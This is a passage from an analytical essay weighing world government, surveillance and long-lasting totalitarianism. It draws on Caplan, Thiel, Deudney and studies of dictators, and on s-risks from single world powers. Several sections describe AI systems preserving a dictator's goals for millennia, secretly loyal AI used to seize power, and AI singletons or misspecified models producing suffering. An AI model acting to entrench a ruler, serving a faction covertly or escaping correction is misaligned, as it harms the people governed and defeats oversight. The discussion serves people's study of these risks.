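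In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of unrest in different parts of China with local government contracts for facial-recognition AI. After unrest, local governments bought more of this technology. To test whether it worked, the economists looked at times when the weather made protest more likely. Places that had already bought more of the technology had less unrest at those times than places that had bought less.

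This is direct evidence that surveillance can help a government suppress protest as well as crime. It also suggests a cycle in which unrest leads officials to buy tools that make later unrest less likely. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software for both commercial customers and the government, so the purchases may also have improved the tools available to the next official.

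### From one country to the world

East Germany and China were already one-party states when their governments built these systems, so the two studies show the effects of surveillance under authoritarian rule. They don't show how often a democracy that adopts surveillance for protection becomes authoritarian. The American phone-records program is a more relevant case, and the United States remained a democracy. But one such case isn't enough to estimate the risk from a much more powerful system.

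A world authority would also differ from any country in ways that could make it better or worse. It would have no foreign enemies, which governments have often used to justify repression. It would govern people with very different religions, languages and political traditions, which might make it hard for one faction to dominate. But those differences could also lead to more resistance and more force to suppress it. Its victims would have no neighboring state to help them or take them in.

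The national cases are therefore much better evidence about the early steps, in which officials widen a law or use a camera against protesters, than about whether a world authority would go on to become totalitarian.

### Tabarrok on the guardian's own weapons

Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom who writes about economics and technology, argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a world surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall, even if it kept to its purpose.

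A protective power would have to stay in control to protect humanity, so it would want better weapons than anyone who might rebel. It would therefore have reason to develop the technologies it banned for others, including nuclear weapons, engineered germs and killer drones. Bostrom himself mentions that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case somebody tried to build one in secret. Tabarrok adds that an AI program that monitored nearly everyone on Earth and could summon armed police would itself be a serious danger.

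The authority would also have reason to hold back other people's inventions. When merchants and industrialists grew rich in feudal Europe, they demanded political influence at the expense of the old landowners. A ruler who feared a similar challenge might ban new industries that threatened nobody's life, including some that might have produced defenses such as a vaccine against an engineered virus or better protective equipment.

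Tabarrok supports the case for free invention with a version of Bostrom's urn in which every black ball has an antidote. Let one black ball and its antidote lie among 100 balls. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at once, the two may also come out together, and the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the black ball rises to

1/2 + 1/2 × 9/99 ≈ 54.5 percent.

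With these illustrative numbers, inventing many things at once helps only a little. Tabarrok also argues that faster progress would shorten the wait for an antidote that comes late. That helps if people survive the wait. Most of his optimism depends on assuming that every danger has an antidote.

A commenter on the essay replied that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and doesn't claim it would cure everything. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the point about incentives. A better reply is that states build terrible weapons largely because their rivals do. The United States and the Soviet Union built their huge arsenals in competition with each other, and an authority with no equal might need far fewer weapons. But Tabarrok points out that some of history's deadliest wars were civil wars, so abolishing borders wouldn't remove the motive to build such weapons.

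In Sotos's example, a million people are each able to end civilization, and the total risk that one of them does is about 1 in 1,000 per year. Giving the weapons to a single authority would lower the risk only if its own yearly chance of ending civilization were below 1 in 1,000. There has never been an authority of this kind whose record anyone could check.

Tabarrok's other main objection is that a government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Existing states could tax pollution within their borders, yet many subsidize fossil fuels because the subsidies benefit influential groups. A world government might have the means to prevent a catastrophe and serve some narrower interest instead. This argument counts against relying on world government, but it doesn't show that the present system of rival states would do better. Tabarrok accepts that limited international policing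 of nuclear weapons and other especially risky technologies could help.

### Deudney on two kinds of insecurity

The political scientist Daniel Deudney considers concentrated power a threat to safety, rather than a sacrifice people must make for it. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he draws on a long tradition of republican thought to argue that people are insecure under both anarchy and hierarchy. Nothing restrains their neighbors from attacking them under anarchy, and nothing restrains their ruler under hierarchy. Secret police can kill people just as invaders can, so a policy that removes one danger by creating the other doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

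Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made the present anarchy among independent states intolerably dangerous. He proposes that states bind one another without placing a ruler above them all. His historical model is the early United States, whose member states kept militias and many powers of their own but gave up the right to make war on each other.

That union ended in civil war in 1861, which suggests that mutual restraint can fail when members disagree about something fundamental. Vetoes also slow everyone down, and a state could use one like that in MIRI's draft treaty to hide a forbidden project as easily as to protect itself from an overbearing authority. Even with an agreement among states, each state would still have to watch its own people to catch a lone attacker in a garage, so it could end up with an unrestrained ruler at home unless its citizens could restrain their government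 too.

### Thiel on fear

Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which makes software for surveillance and data analysis. In talks and essays since 2024, he has described the ruler of a future world state as the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. His political argument doesn't depend on the theology.

In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel discussed two stories from the early twentieth century in which a charismatic man becomes ruler of the world. Neither author gave a convincing reason for everybody to submit. Thiel's explanation is fear of weapons that could end the world, which people have been able to imagine since 1945. A 1946 film presented the choice as "one world or none". People who would never accept total surveillance for its own sake might accept it to stay alive. Under a world state, nobody could move to a better-governed country, so there would be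 no outside check on its taxes or anything else. Thiel compared this to living in East Germany with no way to escape.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in lectures in 2025, Thiel pointed to tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance as existing parts of such a system. An essay he published with Sam Wolfe in the religious magazine *First Things* in 2026 describes the future ruler as a kindly administrator who uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his "Antichrist" theory* (2026) summarizes and criticizes the essay.

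History supports only part of Thiel's account. In 1946, governments were frightened enough to discuss handing atomic energy to an international authority, but they didn't do it, and eight decades of nuclear weapons have not produced a world state. But Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Frightened governments seem much more willing to take power over their own citizens than to give up power to anyone else.

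Thiel also says that people should worry far more about a world state than about Armageddon because hardly anyone worries about a world state. But Bostrom warns of a "totalitarian nightmare", and Ord counts permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. Even if people did neglect the danger, that would be a reason to study it but wouldn't show that it was greater than the danger of Armageddon.

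He makes an important error in saying that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people not to hold too wide a range of views. Bostrom considers changing people's motives but doesn't rely on it.

The main reply to Thiel is that a tyrant can exploit a real danger. If a cheap virus could kill billions, people's fear of it might bring a dictator to power, but refusing the dictator would not remove the virus. Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but he thinks it would be even more dangerous to stop developing them, because people in a society without growth would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and become easier to rule by force. This is a plausible objection to a general halt to technology, but a much weaker one to controlling a few especially deadly inventions. Thiel wants a middle course, with trade and treaties negotiated by people who distrust globalization, but Reason reports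 that his lectures offered no systematic plan.

Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's villain closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. The resemblance is a reason to examine Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Lichtenberg also objects that calling regulators the unwitting soldiers of the Antichrist ends the debate, because nobody can then discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's technology. Thiel said in his lectures that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". But such a ruler would first have to find out who was doing science, and surveillance software would be very useful for that.

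## Whether a world tyranny could last

No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. The Soviet Communist Party held power for 74, though its rule grew much milder after Stalin, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. If such regimes always end within a few generations, a world tyranny would be terrible, but humanity could recover from it.

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that totalitarian regimes must collapse. In "The totalitarian threat," a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that past regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. Apart from military defeat, he attributes their end mainly to new leaders who stopped believing in the system, often because they could see that freer countries were doing better. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries for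 comparison, and new technology might keep unbelievers out of the leadership.

### Why earlier regimes softened or fell

According to Caplan, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and a less aggressive Hitler would probably have ruled until he died. The first claim is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. But he was losing the war by then, and foreign armies still had to remove his party from power.

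Stalin and Mao both died in office, and their power was secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Caplan therefore rejects the common view that these systems ended because they worked so badly. Conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began, and the main change was in who led the party. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers and admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralized the party faithful. The colleagues who later removed him silenced such talk but didn't bring back mass killing. By the 1980s they were running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years. In 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, and his moderate reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union six years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping became leader after Mao's death in 1976 and let people return to fairly normal lives, so the country was no longer totalitarian,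 though it was still a dictatorship.

Caplan thinks both parties could have prevented this if they had made holding power their top priority. The Soviet leaders could have considered only hard-liners, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

Top officials were also the people most likely to travel abroad and see how much richer and happier foreigners were. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. Caplan expects it to fall so far behind that its neighbors could eventually overthrow it at little risk. North Korea has partly avoided this because its nuclear weapons make an invasion dangerous however poor the country is.

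A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it could stop learning without falling behind a rival. Caplan suspects that stagnation would even help it, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule for rulers to follow than "avoid the changes that might bring us down." A few totalitarian powers that divided the Earth among them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would get much of the same benefit, but each extra country would raise the chance that one of them liberalized and made the others look bad.

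The evidence for all this is thin. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and Caplan says that the collapses of the Soviet-bloc regimes were so interconnected that they basically count as one observation. Nobody can check what a hard-liner would have done in 1985. A world regime would also have to deal with people's knowledge of the past. Its officials couldn't visit a freer country, but for several generations they could read about one or hear about it from their grandparents.

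### Testing officials for loyalty

Caplan doesn't think better surveillance of the public would make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every home. The threat to such a regime is the secret skeptic inside the party, who says the right things until he is in charge. If Caplan is right, the most dangerous part of a worldwide protective system is the world authority that runs it, not the cameras. But the cameras would film officials too, and thirty years of recordings might reveal a skeptic better than any interview could.

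He worries more about technologies that could reveal or change how people think. Brain scans might expose doubts. Political attitudes are partly heritable, so a regime might use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party, or even breed obedient citizens. Drugs might make people docile without making them less productive. He adds that a regime with such tools might be less violent than Stalin's, because its subjects would want to do as they were told.

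Such a test would have to be extremely good. Suppose that one senior official in five is a secret skeptic, and that a scan catches 95 percent of skeptics while wrongly failing 5 percent of loyal officials. The share of skeptics among those who pass is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3 percent.

If a new leader took over every 16 years, a regime would go through about 62 successions in a thousand years, with about a 56 percent chance that at least one new leader was a skeptic. If the scan caught 99.9 percent of skeptics, that chance would fall to about 1.6 percent. These inputs are invented, and one skeptical leader might not change anything. Still, a test that would transform politics over the next fifty years could easily be too weak for the next thousand. A faction that controlled the scanner could also fail its rivals and pass its friends.

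A regime could also avoid a bad successor if its ruler never aged. Caplan thinks that if medicine had been able to keep Stalin and Mao in peak condition forever, they would probably still be in power. But an ageless ruler could still die in an accident or be assassinated. If that risk were one in a thousand each year, the ruler would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. If it were one in a hundred, the chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

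### Caplan's 5 percent

Caplan puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5 percent. He also gives estimates for particular conditions:

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
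| The same screening arrives under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall for a thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

These are all guesses, as he more or less says himself. He gives numbers because they make clear what someone believes and how much new evidence should change that belief.

Caplan's estimates imply at most a 20 percent chance that the world unites in that period. If a single world state carries a 25 percent risk of totalitarianism, a 20 percent chance of such a state already accounts for his whole 5 percent estimate (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05). Part of the gap between 0.1 and 25 percent follows by definition, because a world of two hundred independent countries has no world government, totalitarian or otherwise. The 25 percent figure is more informative. Caplan expects any world government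 to begin democratically, so he is mostly estimating how likely a democratic one is to become totalitarian.

In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this scenario, and told anyone whose fears for the future came from his chapter that "you're taking me too seriously". That is consistent with the estimate. If the 5 percent were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would be about 0.5 percent per century, which is a small danger to anyone now alive. Someone who cares about the whole future of humanity has more reason to be alarmed.

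### What happens when a dictator dies

Ordinary dictatorships are much more common than totalitarian ones, and political scientists have studied them systematically. The research institute V-Dem counts about half the world's countries as autocracies. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good, cites this figure in its overview of stable totalitarianism.

The most relevant study for Caplan's argument is Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016), which examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still intact through the following year in 87 percent of these cases, compared with 43 percent when autocrats left in other ways, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention.

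The comparison doesn't show that a ruler's peaceful death protects a regime, because a civil war that drives out the ruler has often destroyed the regime already. Dictators who die in office also tend to be unusually secure. They had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for the others, according to a summary by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz for Good Authority, a political science site. The 87 percent figure does count against the view in a 2015 Carnegie Endowment commentary that authoritarian regimes are "often on the brink of collapse" when a leader suddenly goes. But some do collapse, as Guinea's did after its ruler Sékou Touré died, even though he had a party, a legislature and regular elections.

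An 87 percent survival rate is high for one succession and very low for a long series of them. If a regime changed leaders only when one died, every 16 years, and survived 87 percent of those deaths, its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be

0.87⁶² ≈ 0.02 percent.

To have an even chance of lasting, the regime would need to survive about 98.9 percent of successions. If longer lives let each ruler reign for 200 years, there would be only five successions, and its chance of lasting would be about 50 percent. This calculation overstates the regime's chances by leaving out coups and revolutions that happen while a ruler is alive. But it also understates them, because all 79 dictators had foreign neighbors and a world regime would have none.

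A more serious limitation is that the study measures whether the regime survived, not whether it stayed as brutal. The Soviet Communist Party was still in power a year after Stalin died, and the Chinese party a year after Mao died, so both regimes count as having survived. Yet these are Caplan's main examples of totalitarianism ending. The study suggests that a ruling group can usually hand on power, but it provides much less evidence about whether the group can hand on its fanaticism.

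### Keeping a ruler's goals in a machine

Caplan's regime depends on human successors, whom it has to choose and control. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), now on the website of the research organization Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe an institution that would not need human successors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can do. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run an institution that competently pursued them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They are not forecasting that anyone will build such an institution.

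The institution would begin with a record of the goals. A written constitution is short, so later judges have to decide how it applies to cases its founders never imagined. An AI system that had learned a great deal about the founder's wishes could hold a much fuller record and decide such cases itself. But the founder may have had contradictory wishes, or none about a problem that first arises in three thousand years. The system would then have to make up an answer, which would become the regime's policy.

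The record must also survive. Computers already protect files by keeping several copies, comparing them and repairing any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being damaged in a given year, and the system checks and repairs all of them annually. With three copies, it loses the record only if at least two are damaged in the same year, a chance of about 3 in a million. The median time until that happens is about 230,000 years. With seven copies, at least four must be damaged in the same year, and the median rises to about 20 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

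That works only if the copies fail independently. If a war, a saboteur or a design flaw had a one in 100,000 chance each year of ruining all of them at once, the median survival time would drop to about 69,000 years, however many copies there were. The hardware would also age, so something would have to keep rebuilding it. Still, 69,000 years is more than long enough for a tyranny to count as lasting, and storage is probably the strongest part of the argument.

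A perfect copy of the ruler's goals would help the regime only if its machines acted on them. Developers would have to know how to make very capable AI reliably pursue what somebody intends. If MIRI's researchers are right that nobody is on course to manage this, the dictator would more likely lose power to his own machines. That outcome could be as permanent as the tyranny he had planned.

The machines' goals might also change as they learned. A system that stored its goals separately could learn new facts without changing them, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and AI may turn out to be similar. The institution could keep untouched early copies of each system, ask them to judge the decisions of later copies, and reset any later copy whose goals had drifted. But an early copy would know nothing of what had happened since, so it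 might judge badly, and teaching it enough to understand the case might make it drift in the same direction.

Loyal machines could replace the soldiers, police and clerks who might otherwise disobey, and the ruler's death would no longer matter much. 80,000 Hours describes an AI that controls a state's army, surveillance and cyber defenses and goes on pursuing a dictator's aims long after he dies. But the dictator would first have to hand weapons to a system he probably couldn't inspect himself, so he would have to trust the engineers who built it.

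Finally, the institution would need to be far stronger than anyone who might oppose it, and stay that way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent opponent could still end it. Their argument therefore rules out only the slow causes of decay, such as aging leaders and fading belief. The regime would still have to prevent every serious challenge, which might not be very hard if it already controlled the world and watched everyone in it.

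### What could still bring it down

Until the machines take over, a world ruler would still have to fear the people closest to him. According to the Good Authority summary, most autocrats avoid naming a successor because the heir could gather supporters and take power early. But leaving the succession unsettled risks a fight after the ruler's death. World rule makes the prize larger and removes the foreign enemies who might have kept the rivals united. If two generals each controlled half the regime's weapons, they could recreate the divided world that Caplan thinks is dangerous for totalitarians.

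Frightened subordinates hide bad news, and Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters because a warning sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler contributed to his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan also thinks these regimes can be effective against dangers they take seriously, and Stalin did get his atomic bomb very quickly. A world regime could survive many mistakes that would be fatal to a country with enemies, since nobody would be waiting to invade. It could still overlook a new disease or a failing harvest. This weakness offers little comfort, because an error large enough to destroy a world government might also kill most of its subjects.

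Beliefs also change from one generation to the next. Caplan notes that the founders of totalitarian movements usually believe in their cause, but that over time the leadership cares less about remaking human nature and more about keeping control. A world tyranny might therefore become an ordinary dictatorship without falling. Its subjects would be better off but might have no better chance of removing it, since authoritarian rule has been far more durable than totalitarian rule.

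Distance could help people escape. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a government on Earth would learn of a rebellion there more than four years late, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) argues that such delays and costs make large space empires unlikely, and that advanced civilizations will probably stay compact and use their resources efficiently. But a tyranny that never left the solar system would seldom have to wait more than a few hours for news. Ćirković also thinks that, among the dangers that could still threaten a very advanced civilization, global totalitarianism would be the most likely to last. And a regime that ran on AI could send a copy of its rulers with every ship, though it couldn't supervise them once they arrived.

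The 80,000 Hours overview sets out three steps to a lasting tyranny: a totalitarian regime must emerge, come to dominate a large part of the world, and entrench itself. No state has come close to such dominance. The overview puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1 percent. It gives a dictator who has the technical means and tries to entrench himself only a 5 percent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It calls all these figures very uncertain. The overall estimate is compatible with Caplan's rough 0.5 percent per century, but Caplan's figure is for a world government that lasts a thousand years, while the overview's is for rule over a large part of the world that could last for many millennia or forever.

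AI might make several of the steps easier at once. While Caplan was writing his chapter, Bostrom suggested that whoever first made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that, so he gave this route very little weight in his 5 percent estimate. Later writers take it more seriously. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on work by Davidson and colleagues (2025) on how a small group could seize power with AI systems secretly built to be loyal to it, which would reduce the number of human accomplices it needed. Anyone who finds this plausible has reason to put the risk higher than Caplan did, although a successful coup in one country would still fall far short of a thousand years of world rule.

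It also affects how the steps combine. For illustration, let the chance that a totalitarian regime comes to dominate the world this century be 5 percent. If its chance of then entrenching itself is also 5 percent, the total risk is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent.

But suppose the regime took power using AI that was loyal, capable and stronger than every rival. It would already have most of what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it needs, and the rest of the world would struggle to resist. If that raised its chance of entrenching itself to 50 percent, the overall chance of a lasting tyranny would be 2.5 percent, ten times as high, even if the chance of such a regime taking power stayed the same.

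## Whether a single world power raises or lowers the risk of vast suffering

An s-risk can arise with or without a tyrant, so to judge a singleton by this standard, we have to compare the suffering it would cause or allow with the suffering that would happen without it.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, write that a superintelligent machine that became a singleton could prevent almost any outcome, including vast suffering, or cause vast suffering, depending on its goals. Human rulers of the world would have less power than such a machine, but they too could use their power to prevent vast suffering or to cause it.

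### Competition that nobody chose

Competition can push people into ways of living that almost none of them would have chosen, and a single world power could prevent this. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls such an outcome an "evolutionary future" and gives the rise of farming as a historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but no band could have stopped the change by refusing to farm.

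Digital minds might go through something similar, much faster. Assadi imagines a world in which they do most of the work, and competition could favor those that enjoyed their jobs or those that were terrified of doing them badly. Suppose 1 percent of digital workers are terrified, fear makes them 2 percent more productive, and their owners copy each type in proportion to what it earns. After *n* rounds of copying, the ratio of terrified workers to the rest is

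(1/99) × 1.02ⁿ.

Terrified workers would make up 99 percent of the total after about 464 rounds, or 39 years if the owners made new copies every month. This could happen without any owner being cruel, because those who refused to use terrified workers would lose nearly all of the market.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom warned that unrestrained competition might lead to "the gradual elimination of all forms of being worth caring about", and argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined a worker, straining on a treadmill, whose "next break, which will also be your death, is due in 49 years".

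The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic, expecting copied human minds to work most of the time but be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. They think changes driven by competition are more likely to be bad than good, because a good life needs many things to go right and a single failure can spoil it. But they also cite research finding that slum dwellers were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, so harsh conditions don't always make people miserable. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

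Competition can also reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and will give up a cruel practice once an alternative is cheaper. Machines reduced the demand for slave labor, and meat grown from cells could reduce the demand for factory farming. The harm from competition therefore depends partly on whether the cheapest method hurts anyone.

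Many countries today keep rules and customs that cost them money, which suggests that competition doesn't control everything. Assadi thinks this freedom from competition may be temporary. If a fixed amount of resources can produce only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population might then rise until most people were struggling to survive again. Technology has also changed so quickly in recent centuries that no set of practices has had long to drive out the others.

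A single world power could ban a profitable cruelty everywhere at once. A country that banned terrified digital workers on its own would lose business to countries that didn't, whereas a world power would lose only the extra 2 percent of output those workers produce. But if it wanted that output, it could order every employer to use terrified workers instead of waiting 39 years.

### Suffering inflicted on purpose

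Few people want to hurt others for its own sake, but technology could greatly increase the number of victims each of them could have. Sotala and Gloor imagine game worlds full of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt. Suppose one person in a million wanted to do this, and each had a computer that could run a million conscious minds. The number of victims would be

8,200 people × 1,000,000 minds = 8.2 billion,

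as many as all the people now alive. A world authority would then have a reason to inspect private computers even if nobody could use them to cause extinction. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, includes inadequate security and law enforcement among the conditions that make vast suffering more likely.

The authority might prefer cruelty to banning it, and many people could support that choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A dictator might also use extreme punishments to display power. With enough technology, jailers could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to keep punishing them. A vengeful singleton could impose such a penal code on everyone.

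The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did this on a small scale. According to Sotala and Gloor, it punished even "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture. It also kidnapped defectors and locked them in cargo crates. The Japanese police raided the cult in 1995 and arrested its leader, but if such a group ruled the world, no outside police would exist to raid it.

A power may also harm people, or threaten to, because a rival cares about them. A singleton has a clearer advantage here because it has no equal to threaten or be threatened by. It would end this kind of extortion between states, and between advanced AI systems that serve different parties. Rebels could still use such threats, as could an alien civilization, if one exists.

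### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming shows that a world of many governments can produce a lot of suffering that hardly anybody wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Farmers compete on price, and keeping animals in bad conditions is cheaper.

Ending competition between countries helps farmed animals only if whoever holds power cares about them. A world government could have banned the worst methods of factory farming without worrying about cheap imports. But if voters around the world had elected one in 1970, it would probably have allowed factory farming anyway, because most of them wanted cheap meat.

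Sotala and Gloor suggest ways an indifferent singleton could be worse than rival powers. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behavior, so a ruler that designed its own workers might make them able to feel it. The reasons humans evolved empathy may not apply to a ruler without equals, which wouldn't need its workers' goodwill if it could redesign or replace them.

Such workers might not even have pleasures to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A ruler that provided whatever the workers needed for their tasks might not want them to acquire resources of their own, so it could design them to feel fear and pain but very little joy. But the theory is about evolved creatures, and nobody knows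 whether it would apply to designed minds or whether such minds could feel anything.

If several powers shared the world, a kind one could use its own resources well whatever the others did. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman about civilizations that build computers to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. Since more people favor pleasure than suffering, even a weak preference for kindness could make total happiness greater than total suffering. A single world power without compassion could prevent this by forbidding anyone to create that happiness. But the happiness would not reduce suffering elsewhere, so the argument is less reassuring to someone who prioritizes reducing suffering.

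The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that when politics allows more compromise, even a small group of voters who care about powerless beings could bargain to prevent a large share of the suffering that arises as a by-product of other goals. Suppose designing digital workers that didn't suffer would cost 1 percent of world output. If 10 percent of people cared strongly and had average incomes, they could cover the cost with 10 percent of their income. They could strike this bargain inside a world federation or between independent states, but not with a ruler who already owned everything they could offer.

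### Suffering in nature

A single world power would probably make the least difference to suffering that nobody causes, such as that of animals in the wild. Governments already control the land where these animals live, and they could vaccinate many more of the animals or limit their numbers with contraception. The Center on Long-Term Risk says future civilizations might still do little because they might not care, might value untouched nature more, or might fear making things worse. A world government would remove none of these reasons, though it could organize a program that had to cross borders.

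Having a single world power could matter much more once people settled other planets. If settlers brought wildlife to planets that had none, predators, parasites and disease would spread too, and animals there might suffer for hundreds of millions of years. A single world power could forbid this everywhere, but if it valued wild nature, it could instead spread wildlife to every planet it settled.

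The Center also warns that if people settle distant stars before they have thought carefully about their values, the distances may make it very hard to coordinate later. Someone who wants a worldwide rule against spreading wildlife would therefore have reason to want it before settlement begins, even though that would mean fixing the rule while people knew less.

### A federation, an empire, a dictator and a machine

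A democratic world federation would be the least likely of these to torture its citizens, since they could vote against it. Unpopular minorities and people convicted of crimes would be less safe. The federation could ban cruel methods of production without losing trade, but animals can't vote and digital minds might not be allowed to, so their treatment would depend on voters' sympathy. If the federation left most decisions to its members, one could treat digital minds well and show the others that it was affordable. Helping wild animals would still have to compete with other uses of public money.

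A dominant state would leave other countries in place but be strong enough to overrule them. Britain had some of this power at sea in the nineteenth century. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that slave traders shipped close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, many of them on British ships. After Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807, its navy began to seize other countries' slave ships. Britain's naval superiority had supported the slave trade before it helped suppress it, and enslaved people had no say in either policy.

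A future state might have a much larger lead. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and that a similar leap might take a country from 15 percent to 95. That country's voters would decide how to treat billions of foreigners. It could stop weaker states from fighting, but they might still compete for its business by offering cheaper and crueler labor. It would also decide whether anyone spread wildlife into space.

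Under a dictatorship, all three kinds of suffering would depend heavily on one person's character. A compassionate dictator could order every factory farm in the world to close, even if most people wanted cheap meat, and could spend a fortune on helping wild animals. A sadistic or vengeful one could use the same power to build the torture prisons that Sotala and Gloor fear. A compassionate dictator is less likely if ruthless people are better at gaining power. A dictator who was neither kind nor cruel might never learn about by-product suffering, because subordinates would have little reason to report a problem that didn't threaten the regime.

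An AI singleton's behavior would depend on its goals, which its makers might get wrong. Sotala and Gloor think a well-programmed superintelligence is currently the most likely candidate for a singleton that prevents vast suffering, because they consider a world government or a worldwide convergence of values unlikely soon. But a machine that cared only about humans might protect every human and let its digital workers suffer. It might also simulate people in such detail that the simulations were conscious, experiment on them and then delete them.

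A machine that cared about suffering could still cause it. Sotala and Gloor take from Bostrom an estimate that each second's delay in settling space costs 10¹⁴ potential lives. If it took a year to design robots that could do the work without pain, the delay would cost

10¹⁴ lives per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ lives.

A machine that counted every one of those lives as a loss might send robots that suffered instead of waiting.

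The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries about a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving a machine good goals. Most machines with badly wrong goals would be indifferent to suffering. But if developers had trained a machine to pay close attention to suffering, a small error might make it produce suffering instead of preventing it. OpenAI once had a harmless version of this problem. Its researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. They could fix the bug and retrain the model, but this might be impossible with a machine that already controlled the world.

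### One power or five

An invented example helps to show what the number of powers changes by itself. Call a power cruel if it fills its territory with suffering, whether on purpose or through indifference, and let each power have a 10 percent chance of being cruel. If one power rules everything, there is a 10 percent chance that the whole world is under cruelty. If five independent powers of equal size share the world, the chance that all of them are cruel is

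0.1⁵ = 0.001 percent,

but the chance that at least one is cruel is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

In both cases, an average of 10 percent of the world lives under cruel rule. With a single power, either the whole world does or none of it does. With five powers, cruel rule everywhere is very unlikely, but cruel rule somewhere is quite likely. Someone who cares only about the expected amount of suffering has no reason so far to prefer either arrangement.

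How the five powers treat one another can break the tie. The table gives the results under several simple assumptions, and the text below explains them.

| What happens | Average share of the world under cruelty | Chance that the whole world is |
|---|---|---|
| One power rules everything | 10% | 10% |
| Five powers leave one another alone | 10% | 0.001% |
| Decent powers often free their neighbors | 5.3% | 0.001% |
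| A cruel power sometimes conquers everybody | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| All five copy one power at random | 10% | 10% |
| All five copy a decent power if there is one | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| All five copy a cruel power if there is one | 41% | 41% |

The rescue assumption is that when only one or two powers are cruel, the others end the cruelty half the time, perhaps by invading, imposing sanctions or taking in refugees. The conquest assumption is that whenever at least one power is cruel, there is a 25 percent chance that a cruel power takes over the whole world.

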